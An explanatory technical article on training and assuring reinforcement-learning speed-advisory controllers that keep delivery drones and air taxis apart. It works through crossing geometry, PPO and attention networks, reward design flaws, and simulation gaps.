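# Safety assurance of learned tactical separation controllers for urban air mobility

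## What is tactical separation, and what would a learned controller do?

Urban air mobility is the planned use of small, mostly electric aircraft to carry people and goods at low altitude over cities. Its best-known form is the passenger air taxi, while delivery drones already fly in some suburbs. Human controllers use radar and radio to keep airliners apart, but they may be unable to do the same for air taxis safely under today's rules. SkyGrid's *Understanding AFR*, an industry proposal, predicts that air taxi flights will be about as frequent as flights at major airports. Engineers are therefore looking to software to keep air taxis and drones apart.

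Tactical separation is the in-flight part of keeping aircraft apart. A system predicts that two aircraft will come too close and changes the speed, heading or height of at least one of them while there is still time to do so gently. The learned controllers discussed here change only speed. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with many internal numbers that a computer tunes during training. Every few seconds it issues a speed advisory, which is an instruction to accelerate, hold speed or slow down, while the aircraft stays on its planned route. The aircraft making the decision is the ownship, and any nearby aircraft it must avoid is an intruder. Much of the research simulates small delivery drones, so its distances and speeds do not apply directly to passenger aircraft.

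### The layers that keep aircraft apart

*UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model* (2020), by the UTM Research Transition Team of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA, follows the International Civil Aviation Organization in using three layers for drones: planning before departure, separation in flight, and collision avoidance once separation has failed. *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 NASA memorandum by Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, divides the middle layer in two and assigns times to it, counted back from the moment when two aircraft would nearly collide.

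| Layer | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deconfliction | Before departure | Changes departure times or routes so that flight plans do not clash |
| Tactical separation | From three minutes to one minute before | Changes speed, heading or height, then returns the aircraft to its route |
| Detect-and-avoid | One minute or less before | Handles conflicts that the system found late or failed to resolve |
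| Collision avoidance | Last, with no fixed time | Gets the aircraft as far apart as possible, as fast as possible |

These boundaries are approximate. The FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team calls its timeline notional because the reach of each layer depends on sensors, data links and the type of hazard, and neighbouring layers can overlap.

In the FAA-NASA scheme, each operator files blocks of airspace with start and end times, and a strategic service compares them with those of other operators. An operator whose blocks overlap another's can revise the plan, negotiate, or take off anyway as long as tactical protections are in place. If the flight takes off anyway, the tactical layer has to handle a conflict that was known before departure, in addition to those that arise unexpectedly in flight.

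Planners could try to remove every conflict before take-off, mostly by holding aircraft on the ground, which *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (2025) treats as the typical strategic tool. But *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) says that guaranteeing separation this way significantly reduces efficiency, and adds tactical advisories for that reason. Wind and late departures also create conflicts in plans that had none when the operators filed them. However, SkyGrid's *AAM Deconfliction* points out that strategic and tactical systems running without coordination can issue contradictory advisories or reach a deadlock.

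Researchers often assume that a working collision avoidance system backs up the tactical layer. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) relies on the on-board systems TCAS or ACAS X to command a climb or descent when speed changes cannot resolve a conflict. Airliners carry such equipment, but a small delivery drone may not, because its weight, power and cost are tightly limited.

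### How close is too close

A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will come too close if nobody acts. A loss of separation occurs when the distance between them falls below the required minimum. For airliners under radar control, the usual horizontal minimum is 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) en route and 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) near airports, unless the aircraft are at least 1,000 feet (305 m) apart vertically.

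Aircraft should also remain "well clear" of each other, a margin they would lose before a near mid-air collision. Pilots have traditionally judged this margin by eye, but software needs a number. The *A2 Final Report* (2021) from ASSURE, a university consortium that does drone research for the FAA, describes how researchers developed criteria for small drones using an expert panel and simulated encounters between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

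A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is an approach so close that a collision was possible. In crewed aviation, the threshold is 500 feet (152 m), and TCAS uses a narrower definition of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically. The FAA-NASA team accepts this measure for encounters between a drone and a crewed aircraft. It reports no agreement for encounters between two drones, because the measure was based on the risk to people on board and drones carry no people.

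Researchers have filled the gap by choosing their own distances. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated 20 delivery drones on four fixed routes over Frisco, Texas, using the open-source traffic simulator BlueSky. They set the NMAC distance at 100 m and the well-clear distance at 500 m. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a study of small drones with degraded satellite navigation, uses a single horizontal threshold of 100 m as both the separation standard and the NMAC distance, so every loss of separation is also a near mid-air collision. An NMAC count is hard to interpret without knowing the distance used, because two drones that pass 120 m apart at the same height have had an NMAC by the crewed-aviation measure but not by the measure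 in either study.

Standards bodies have not settled the question. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) applies to smaller drones that encounter crewed aircraft. A separate draft, ASTM's *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements*, covers aircraft that broadcast their positions, and its scope includes a process for setting well-clear and NMAC distances according to risk.

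### A crossing, in numbers

Suppose two drones are flying at the same height on routes that cross at right angles. Each flies at 20 m/s, the cruising speed in the simulations of Yarramreddy and colleagues. Both are 2,400 m from the crossing point, so at that speed they will reach it together in two minutes. If one drone, the ownship, slows by a tenth to 18 m/s and stays at that speed, it will have covered 18 × 120 = 2,160 m when the other, the intruder, reaches the crossing. The ownship will then be 240 m away.

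The drones come somewhat closer than that, because the ownship keeps moving while the intruder flies clear. At *s* seconds after the intruder passes the crossing, it is 20*s* metres beyond the point and the ownship is 240 − 18*s* metres short of it, so the distance between them is

$$d(s)=\sqrt{(20s)^2+(240-18s)^2}.$$

The distance between the aircraft is smallest after about six seconds, at 178 m. They avoid an NMAC (100 m threshold) but do not stay well clear (500 m threshold). To stay well clear, the ownship would have had to slow by about 5.2 m/s two minutes ahead, or 3.6 m/s three minutes ahead.

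The gap is the change in speed multiplied by the time left, so it shrinks quickly when the decision comes late:

| Time before the crossing | Gap from slowing by 2 m/s | Closest approach | Slowdown needed to miss by 100 m (rounded up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 s | 240 m | 178 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 60 s | 120 m | 89 m | 2.3 m/s |
| 30 s | 60 m | 45 m | 4.3 m/s |
| 10 s | 20 m | 15 m | 11.0 m/s |

The table makes the late cases look better than they would be, because it assumes the speed changes instantly. The weaker of the two drone types in the Frisco simulation, which Sharifi and colleagues modelled on Amazon's MK30, brakes at 1.02 m/s². It would need almost 11 seconds to slow by 11 m/s, and by then the intruder would have gone through the crossing.

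The method fails, however early it starts, when the two drones fly straight towards each other on the same line. Slowing one by 2 m/s reduces their closing speed from 40 to 38 m/s, so they still meet, about six seconds later. To avoid each other, at least one must turn or change height.

Speed control therefore depends on route design. If corridors run one way and aircraft meet only where routes merge or cross, timing is enough to keep them apart, and no aircraft has to leave its corridor and look for a path clear of buildings and other traffic. In the FAA-NASA scheme, a new path also means that somebody must announce the changed plan to the other operators. Slowing down avoids that announcement only while the flight stays within its filed times, and the ownship in the example reaches the crossing 13 seconds late.

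It also becomes an obstacle to the drones behind it. If another drone is following 300 m behind at 20 m/s, the gap shrinks to 60 m after two minutes, which is an NMAC by the drone studies' measure, unless the follower slows as well. The drone behind the follower then has the same problem, so in dense traffic one advisory can require several more.

To act early, a controller must detect the other aircraft early. In the example, the drones are about 3.4 km apart when the ownship slows. Yarramreddy and colleagues gave their simulated drones a broadcast range of 6 km, which is more than enough. The drones of Sharifi and colleagues sense each other at 750 or 1,000 m. On a right-angled crossing at 20 m/s, a range of 1,000 m gives about 35 seconds' warning, and faster flight gives less. A controller with that range acts within the last minute, which NASA's scheme assigns to detect-and-avoid, although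 Sharifi and colleagues call the task tactical deconfliction. Yarramreddy and colleagues note that very little drone research has addressed the window from three minutes to one.

### Policy, observation, action and reward

A programmer could write the rule for the crossing by hand, so that if two drones will arrive at the same time, the one on the left slows down. A learned controller develops its rule by trial and reward in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning.

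The *observation* is the information the aircraft has when it makes a decision. In the Frisco simulation, each drone observes its distance to the next waypoint, its own speed, heading and acceleration, and the distance, speed, heading and acceleration of each relevant intruder. The drones get the intruders' data from Remote ID, the identification signal that US rules require drones to broadcast. The FAA-NASA team cautioned that a low-performance broadcast such as Remote ID might be good enough only for general awareness of traffic.

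The *action* is what the aircraft may do. In the Frisco simulation, the aircraft chooses every three seconds whether to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. In the satellite-navigation study, it also changes speed, in steps of about 2.57 m/s (5 knots). The NASA memorandum shows that the same method can control heading instead of speed. Its policy chooses among 91 headings, from 45 degrees left of the original route to 45 degrees right.

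The *policy* is the function that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Here it is a neural network. NASA's network is small by current standards, with ten inputs, three layers of 64 units, and one output for each heading.

The *reward* is a score that the simulator returns after each action. Coming close to an intruder lowers the score, as do needless speed changes and delay, and reaching the destination raises it. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total over the whole flight. Designers usually discount later rewards. With the factor of 0.99 in the NASA work and one decision every three seconds, a penalty 40 decisions, or two minutes, ahead still counts for about two thirds as much as an immediate one. A policy can therefore learn to slow down long before anything has gone wrong. The designers choose what the score measures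 but not how the policy achieves a high score, so a badly chosen score can produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

The intruder in the crossing example also never changed speed, whereas real intruders react. If both drones slow to 18 m/s at the same moment, they still arrive together, 13 seconds later, so slowing down has not separated them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several aircraft act in the same simulated airspace during training, so each policy develops against traffic that responds. In NASA's simpler experiment, one learning aircraft, a simulated DJI Phantom 4, faced one intruder at a time.

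### On board or on the ground, advice or command

The FAA-NASA scheme allows the tactical function to run on the ground or on board the aircraft. A ground service can combine reports from many aircraft and radars, so it covers a wider area and has data on closed airspace and other flight plans. An on-board system has less information but keeps working when the data link fails. Because links do fail, the scheme requires an automatic collision avoidance system on board every drone that flies beyond its operator's sight, whatever the ground service can do.

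The scheme also has levels for how much the system decides. Informative guidance shows traffic on a map, suggestive guidance shows a range of possible manoeuvres, and directive guidance specifies one. The pilot may then have to command the manoeuvre, or may only be able to veto it before the aircraft carries it out. With the pilot "off the loop", the aircraft acts and nobody can intervene. The team left this mode subject to any limits the FAA imposes.

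SkyGrid proposes a strong version of the ground option for air taxis. An automated traffic system would issue instructions tens of seconds to several minutes ahead, including changes of cruising speed within a range that each flight declares in advance. In most of the learned drone controllers, each aircraft instead decides for itself, using what its neighbours broadcast. The papers call the chosen speeds advisories, but the simulator applies them at once, with no pilot to delay or refuse them. The experiments therefore in effect test a command system, and a version that advised a human would also need evidence about how long the human takes to respond.

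### Air taxis and delivery drones at the end of 2026

By December 2026, no air taxi company had sold a ticket, and no electric vertical take-off aircraft had an FAA type certificate, the design approval required for commercial service. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) describes a year of trial flights under a federal pilot programme with eight projects across 28 states. Electric and hybrid aircraft carried medicines, disaster supplies and a genetically modified pig heart. Some flights tested autonomy. Joby's converted Cessna Caravan crossed the United States with a safety pilot on board and an operator monitoring it from the ground. According to Joby, the pilot made no control inputs on the eastbound leg.

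The dense traffic that would call for automated separation is still a forecast. The FAA expects 24,600 departures in the first full year of service, with seven aircraft in two markets, and about 1.6 million departures a year by the sixth year (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Forecasts 24,600 AAM Flights in First Year*). The agency has not said which calendar year will be the first.

Delivery drones are further along. A Flytrex press release, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026), reports that Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace near Dallas in January and February 2026. The companies kept their drones apart through strategic deconfliction, in which their systems exchange planned routes and adjust them automatically. Flytrex reported no airspace conflicts, which is evidence for strategic deconfliction at that traffic density. Wing and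 the helicopter maker Robinson disagree about whether planning will suffice as traffic grows, according to Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges*. A product aimed at the tactical layer, the "digital air traffic controller" described in Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale*, was still in development in August 2026.

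No learned separation controller appears to be in routine use for drones or air taxis. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) reports a demonstration of one on a full-size aircraft, a Cessna Caravan 208. The system steered around other traffic horizontally instead of adjusting speed along a fixed route.

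## How is a speed-advisory policy trained?

A policy begins as a network filled with random numbers, so at first it changes the drones' speeds without regard to traffic. A training program runs the policy through simulated traffic and scores the result. It then adjusts the numbers slightly to make actions that turned out well more likely, and repeats the process. Sharifi and colleagues did this 2,500 times for delivery drones over Frisco, which came to about 500 hours of simulated flying and took more than seven hours on one graphics card.

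### One round over Frisco

Each round, called an episode, sends the 20 drones along their four routes, each about 10.3 km long. The routes merge in pairs at two waypoints, and the two merged streams then cross at a third. Company A flies ten of the drones and company B the other ten, and both merges mix the two fleets. Every three seconds, the program goes through the same steps for each drone:

1. The simulator supplies the observation, which covers the drone's own state and that of each relevant intruder within sensing range.
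2. The network turns the observation into a probability for each of the three actions. It also produces a single number, the value, which estimates how much reward the drone will still collect.
3. The program draws one action at random according to those probabilities, so even an unpromising action gets an occasional try.
4. The simulator moves all the drones forward by three seconds and returns a reward for each.
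5. The program stores the observation, the action and the reward.

The episode ends when every drone has arrived, come within 100 m of another or run out of time, typically after about 12 simulated minutes. The program then updates the network and uses it in the next episode.

A drone observes only the relevant intruders, meaning those that will reach the next merge or crossing before it does. This keeps the decision simple, but the drone has no information about the aircraft behind it, so the follower has to adjust its speed. The observation also omits the direction to each intruder. On four fixed routes, the drone can infer much of this from the intruder's heading, but on unfamiliar routes it might not be able to.

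The stronger drone type, modelled on Wing's Hummingbird, accelerates or brakes at 1.71 m/s², so one advisory can change its speed by about 5.1 m/s over a full three-second step. For the weaker type, the change is about 3.1 m/s.

### Attention: handling any number of intruders

The number of intruders changes from moment to moment, whereas an ordinary network layer takes a fixed number of inputs. An attention layer gets round this by boiling the intruders down to one weighted average. The network first converts the ownship's state into a list of 64 numbers, *s*, and each intruder's state into a list of the same length, *h*. It then gives every intruder a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the intruders with those weights:

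$$\text{score}_i=s^{\top}W h_i,\qquad \eta_i=\frac{e^{\text{score}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\text{score}_j}},\qquad c=\sum_i \eta_i\,h_i.$$

Training adjusts *W*, a grid of numbers, so the network learns which intruders should count most. Three intruders with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth appears with a score of 0, the weights become about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, and the average *c* is still a list of the same length. Two more layers of 128 units then produce the action probabilities and the value.

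Because the weights always add up to one, two intruders in identical states produce the same average as one of them alone. Real aircraft are never in quite the same state, but the output of such a layer reflects what the most important intruder is doing better than how many intruders there are.

### The policy update

After an episode, the program has to work out which actions deserve credit. It compares what happened with what the network expected. If *V* is the value estimate, *r* the reward and γ the discount factor, the surprise at step *t* is

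$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Suppose the network predicts that a drone will lose 0.30 in reward over the rest of its flight. The drone slows down and loses 0.02 in that step, and the network now predicts a further loss of only 0.20. With a discount factor of 0.99, the prediction error is −0.02 − 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.082. The error is positive, so slowing down turned out better than predicted.

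The benefit of slowing down may take a while to appear, so the program adds later surprises with shrinking weights. The total is the *advantage* of the action:

$$A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020), in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.95. With those values, a surprise 20 decisions later counts about 29% as much as an immediate one.

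The obvious next step is to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The difficulty is that the records describe traffic under the old policy. If the program changes the policy a great deal, they no longer describe what the new one would encounter. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by removing the gain from large changes. Their method, usually shortened to PPO, maximises

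$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\zeta_t(\theta)\,A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\zeta_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \zeta_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The terms are as follows:

- θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network.
- π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* when it observes *s*.
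- ζ is the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old one, so it equals 1 before the update begins.
- ε sets how far that ratio can move before the gain stops. With the usual value of 0.2, which Sharifi and colleagues also use, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.
- "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it.
- "min" takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped results.
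- 𝔼 is the average over the recorded steps.

Suppose a drone slowed down, the old policy gave that action a probability of 0.40, and the advantage was 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.48 makes the ratio 1.2 and the term 0.60. Raising it to 0.60 makes the ratio 1.5, but clipping keeps the term at 0.60, so the larger increase has no added benefit. If the advantage was −0.5 and the probability still rose to 0.60, the minimum is the unclipped −0.75, not the clipped −0.60. The penalty for a change in the wrong direction therefore applies in full, and the next adjustment lowers the probability.

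Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training with clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average. Training without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39, because on one task it left the policy much worse than random.

Clipping helps keep training stable by removing the incentive to move the ratio out of range, though the ratio can still move there. It is not a safety feature, because it does not limit how close the drones come to each other.

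Sharifi and colleagues add two terms to the loss. One trains the value estimate by penalising the square of the advantage. The other is a small bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities, which discourages the network from settling on one action too soon. The program works on batches of 512 records and makes eight passes after each episode. Their paper describes minimising this loss but omits the minus sign that Brittain and colleagues put before the clipped term. Minimising the formula as printed would train the drones to favour worse actions. This is presumably a misprint, since rewards rose during training, but anyone assessing such a controller would need the code as well as the paper.

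### Many learners in one airspace

PPO was designed for one learner in a world whose rules stay the same. In shared airspace, the other aircraft are part of each drone's world, and they are learning too. For drone *i*, the chance that its action *a* leads from situation *s* to situation *s′* is

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where the subscript −*i* stands for all the other aircraft. The physics, *P*, never changes. The others' policy, π, changes at every update, so the same action in the same situation starts to have different results.

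In the crossing example, slowing down works for the ownship only while the intruder holds its speed. If both aircraft learn to slow down in the same episodes, both soon get evidence that slowing down fails and may switch back. Brittain and colleagues note that training aircraft independently, with each treating the others as part of the environment, often fails for this reason.

Each aircraft has to learn while the others' behaviour is also changing. *Centralised training with decentralised execution* reduces this problem. During training, all the aircraft pool their records and update one shared network. In flight, each runs its own copy on its own observations and needs no instructions from a central computer. The aircraft can still act differently, since each observes the traffic from its own position. The others' behaviour still changes with every update, but all the aircraft change together,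 and clipping discourages large changes.

Real operators would probably not share their software, so Sharifi and colleagues pooled records within each company but not between them. Each fleet trained one policy against another that it could not inspect and that kept changing. The rewards of both fleets settled after about 1,200 episodes. This is encouraging, but it applies only to two particular policies that trained together. If company B later installs an update, company A's drones will be flying among aircraft they never trained with, even though their own software has not changed.

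### How the methods developed

Most of these ideas come from work that Marc Brittain and Peng Wei began with airliners. Their first multi-agent version, in 2019, gave each aircraft data on a fixed number of its closest neighbours. Somebody had to choose that number for each airspace, and an important aircraft could be left out. Their next version fed data on the other aircraft, one at a time, into an LSTM, a neural network with a memory. It accepted any number of aircraft but retained most about those it processed last. Brittain and Wei put the closest aircraft last, although a distant one heading for the same crossing can matter more than a near one about to clear it.

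The 2020 paper replaced the LSTM with attention, which doesn't need its inputs in a particular order. It also added a small penalty for changing speed. Running 30 simulations in parallel cut training from 5–8 days to 3–5 hours. The test traffic was 30 simulated Airbus A320s in en route airspace, with a separation minimum of 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) and a decision every 12 seconds. In the hardest of three route layouts, all 30 aircraft got through without losing separation in each of 200 test episodes. The LSTM version averaged 29.57 aircraft per episode and the fixed-number version 28.76.

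At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023), in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, kept the attention layer but replaced PPO with *soft actor-critic*. That method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where 𝓗 is the entropy of the policy and α sets how much it counts. In PPO, entropy is a bonus added to each update. Here it is part of the long-term total, so the policy also gains by reaching situations in which several actions remain acceptable.

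PPO needs records from the current policy, so the simulators have to wait for each update, whereas soft actor-critic can also learn from records that older policies produced, which lets the simulators keep running. Over the same number of training iterations, soft actor-critic processed 2.36 billion records and the PPO version processed 256 million. The Lincoln Laboratory team also added climbing and descending to the actions.

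They tested both methods on simulated air taxi traffic over New York, counting an NMAC when two aircraft came within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically. When at least 95% of the aircraft carried the soft actor-critic policy, NMACs fell to about a twentieth of the number with no separation system. When 75% or fewer carried a policy, the older PPO method did better. A policy that does better when nearly all aircraft carry it can therefore do worse in mixed traffic, which a city would have while operators were still installing it. Soft actor-critic also had about nine times as much training data, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the methods came from the algorithm and how much from the extra training.

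The latest design is the transformer, which comes from language processing and lets the ownship and all the intruders exchange information through attention. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* again uses PPO and a policy that changes only speed. In BlueSky simulations of aircraft that can hover, with an NMAC distance of 500 feet, its smallest transformer averaged 0.002 NMACs per episode, compared with 0.027 for a network built from attention alone.

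### The reward over Frisco

All these methods pursue whatever the reward measures. Sharifi and colleagues built theirs from the following parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Another drone closer than 100 m | −1, and both drones leave the simulation |
| Another drone between 100 m and 500 m away | From −0.1 at 100 m to 0 at 500 m, at every step |
| Each step in flight | −0.0001 |
| Speed within 5.14 m/s of the minimum | −0.001 per step |
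| Speed within 2.57 m/s of the maximum | −0.0001 per step |
| Slowing down or accelerating | −0.0001 |
| Choosing a different action from last time | −0.00001 |
| Arriving within 50 m of the destination | +0.1 |
| Still flying after 18 minutes | −1, and the drone leaves the simulation |

Between 100 m and 500 m, the separation term for a distance *d* in metres is

$$R(d)=0.1\left(-1+\frac{d-100}{500-100}\right).$$

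At 300 m, the fraction is one half, so the penalty is 0.05 per step. Without discounting, 20 such steps, or one minute, add up to a penalty of 1.0, the same as for an NMAC. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching that total takes 23 steps.

The reward can score a flight with a near mid-air collision (NMAC) above one that arrives safely, although hardly anybody responsible for safety would choose the flight with the NMAC. A drone that follows another at 300 m for two minutes and then arrives safely loses 2.0 for following that closely and gains 0.1 for arriving, for a total of −1.9. A drone that has an NMAC at the start of those two minutes loses only 1.0.

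This odd ranking does not lead the trained drones into near collisions when they have room to drop back. A drone 300 m behind another can widen the gap to 500 m in less than a minute by slowing down by 5 m/s, and the speed changes barely reduce its reward. The ranking matters when there is no room to drop back, as at a crowded merge, which is also when a separation controller is most needed. A few NMACs remained after training, and the reward alone does not show whether they were unavoidable or just penalized less than the alternatives.

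### Why a reward is not a safety requirement

A safety requirement sets a limit, such as a maximum number of NMACs per million flight hours, and a shorter delay or a smoother flight cannot make up for exceeding it. A reward function assigns weights to NMACs, delay and smoothness, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward. A policy with more NMACs can therefore score higher if it reduces delay or smooths the flight enough.

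In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) introduced a simple test for flawed reward functions, which checks whether the reward ranks two outcomes the same way as people, who can easily tell which is better. They compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of nine published driving rewards, seven scored the crash higher.

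A drone that hovers out of everyone's way until its 18 minutes run out is the equivalent of a parked car over Frisco. It is penalized 0.36 for flying slowly, about 0.04 for time and 1.0 for the timeout, or 1.4 in total. The penalty for an NMAC is 1.0, so this reward also ranks an NMAC above hovering until the timeout. A heavy timeout penalty has some justification, because a drone that hovers too long runs out of battery, but the ranking is still hard to defend if the drone has a safe place to land.

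Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward allows in exchange for a successful trip. The two driving rewards that passed the first test did badly on this one. Even under the stricter one, driving would be acceptable in a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

The same calculation works for the drones. An uneventful eight-minute flight earns about 0.084, which is the arrival bonus less the cost of time. A flight with an NMAC halfway loses about 1.008. If cancelling the flight scores zero, then flying and cancelling are equally good when the probability *p* of an NMAC satisfies

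$$0.084\,(1-p)-1.008\,p=0,$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.077, or one flight in 13. An NMAC at 100 m is much milder than a crash, and the simulated drones had no option to cancel. Even so, no operator would ask a regulator to approve that rate.

Designers could raise the penalty for an NMAC. If it were 1,000 instead of 1, the break-even point would fall to about one flight in 12,000. Knox and colleagues discuss the usual objection that a policy facing such a penalty early in training may learn to stay put and never discover how to travel safely. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the policy improves. That would give training a better reward to aim for, but designers would still have to count the finished policy's NMACs to find out whether it meets a given limit.

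In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Quiet and Safe UAM Traffic Management*, Murthy, Clarke and colleagues (2025) show how directly the reward weights can affect safety. They adapted the 2020 attention network to choose altitudes instead of speeds, and divided its reward between quietness and vertical separation. In BlueSky, they simulated 136 aircraft, with performance similar to a Eurocopter EC135 helicopter, on routes over South Austin. Once quietness made up 70% or more of the reward, every aircraft flew at the highest of the five altitude levels all the time. Noise on the ground fell, but crowding and losses of separation (aircraft within 150 m of each other) increased. The training had worked as intended, and the loss of safety came from the weights the designers had chosen.

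A poor safety result can also have causes other than the reward. In the transformer study, the largest network kept closest to its desired speeds and had the most NMACs, 0.037 per episode. The study suggests that large networks may concentrate too much on the reward for speed, or that they needed more training. The reward deducted 100 points for an NMAC, and the largest network earned the lowest total reward of the three sizes. This fits too little training better than a badly weighted reward, because the network did poorly even on the reward it was trained to maximize.

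### What removing the aircraft hides

When two drones come within 100 m of each other over Frisco, the simulator deletes both. This prevents one encounter from generating a long string of penalties, which is convenient for training, but it also affects what the policy learns and what the researchers count.

A drone that has an NMAC receives a single penalty of 1.0 and no penalties after that, so two minutes at 300 m can lead to a larger total penalty than an NMAC.

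The airspace then becomes emptier for the other drones. Because the 20 drones disappear in pairs, an episode can have at most about ten NMACs, however bad the policy is. When Sharifi and colleagues let the drones choose speeds at random, they counted about eight NMACs per episode, nearly all at the two merges and only 0.1 at the crossing. The count at the crossing was low because most of the drones had disappeared before reaching it, not because the crossing was safe.

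Deletion also means that the policy is never trained at separations below 100 m, and that a pass at 99 m receives the same penalty as a pass at 1 m. A real drone that passes another at 90 m flies on, perhaps towards a third, and its policy then has to act in a situation that never occurred in training.

The simulation may miss some encounters because of its three-second step. Two of the faster drones, crossing at right angles at their top speed of about 45 m/s, move 190 m relative to each other in one step. If they miss by 50 m, they are within 100 m of each other for only 2.7 seconds. A simulator that checked distances only once per step could miss the event, so neither the reward nor the NMAC count would include it. Developers can keep deleting drones during training, but test the finished policy with both drones flying on and record the closest distance between steps.

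## Does training on simulated flight plans prepare a policy for unfamiliar traffic?

The Frisco policies trained on four fixed routes, with 20 drones per episode. A controller in service would encounter other routes, rush hours, wind and late departures, and developers cannot simulate every combination. Experiments have given mixed results. Policies that trained on varied traffic coped well with some new route layouts, while one that trained on a single schedule lost about half its benefit on another schedule. Heavy traffic can also overwhelm a policy on the routes it trained on.

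### Two meanings of "offline"

Developers train these policies offline, meaning that training ends before any aircraft flies with them. They then freeze the network's parameters, so the policy in service is the one they tested and does not learn from its mistakes in flight. Any improvement requires a new version, which they must test again.

*Offline reinforcement learning*, by contrast, means learning from a fixed set of records, such as logs of past flights, without trying any actions. The speed-advisory policies described so far are not trained this way. As Brittain, Alvarez and colleagues explain in *AAM-Gym* (2022), reinforcement learning usually collects its own data by acting in an environment. In a simulator, that data can include NMACs that would be too dangerous to stage with real aircraft.

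Flight logs would contain few close encounters, because pilots and controllers avoid them. A simulator can generate as many as needed, and it is the only practical source of training data while there is hardly any air taxi traffic to record. But the developers choose the simulated flight plans, so the policy is never trained on traffic that those plans cannot produce.

### Where the flight plans come from

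A simulated flight plan typically contains a route, a departure time and a cruising speed. A program draws some of these at random and keeps the others fixed, and that choice determines which traffic will be familiar to the policy.

| Study | What varies in training | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Yarramreddy and colleagues | The angle between two routes, from 20° to 160° | Two drones at 20 m/s and the same height, each 4 km from the conflict |
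| *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM* | Departure times, in 100 schedules of 30 flights | Three routes |
| Brittain and colleagues (*AAM-Gym*) | Nothing: one schedule of 100 aircraft over 25 minutes | Helicopter routes around New York |
| *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* | Position and angle of two routes, 1 to 20 aircraft, desired speeds of 60 to 120 knots | Always two straight routes |

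The New York schedule has the most realistic basis. A planning tool took a model of taxi demand, assigned 1% of that demand to air travel and spread 100 aircraft over 29 take-off and landing sites. It gave each flight a cruising speed between 87 and 150 knots and a random height error of up to 100 feet (30 m). The resulting traffic has busy and quiet areas, much as a city's would, but it reflects only one forecast of where people will want to fly.

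### What the simulators leave out

BlueSky, which most of these studies use, simulates large numbers of aircraft quickly and keeps each within the speed and acceleration limits of its type. AAM-Gym is a testbed that connects learning algorithms to simulators such as BlueSky and supplies scenarios and safety measures. NASA's simulator, Fe3, models the physics in more detail, including how small quadrotors fly and how much power they use. It runs many encounters in parallel on graphics processors.

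These tools model the geometry of traffic well, but the experiments that use them leave out much of what happens in real flight. In the AAM-Gym experiment, aircraft appear at cruising height above their departure points, because nobody has settled how air taxis will take off and land. The transformer study assumes accurate positions and error-free communication. In Fe3, the simulated drone turns at up to 150 degrees per second, so a 45-degree change of heading takes only 0.3 seconds, with no pilot response time added.

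A delayed response matters most when little time is left. In the earlier crossing example, with both drones at 20 m/s and 30 seconds from the crossing, the ownship has to slow by 4.3 m/s to miss the intruder by 100 m. If a pilot or a data link takes 10 seconds to respond, the ownship has to slow by 6.1 m/s. The same delay makes little difference two minutes before the crossing. A policy trained with instant responses may learn to wait longer than is safe when responses are slower.

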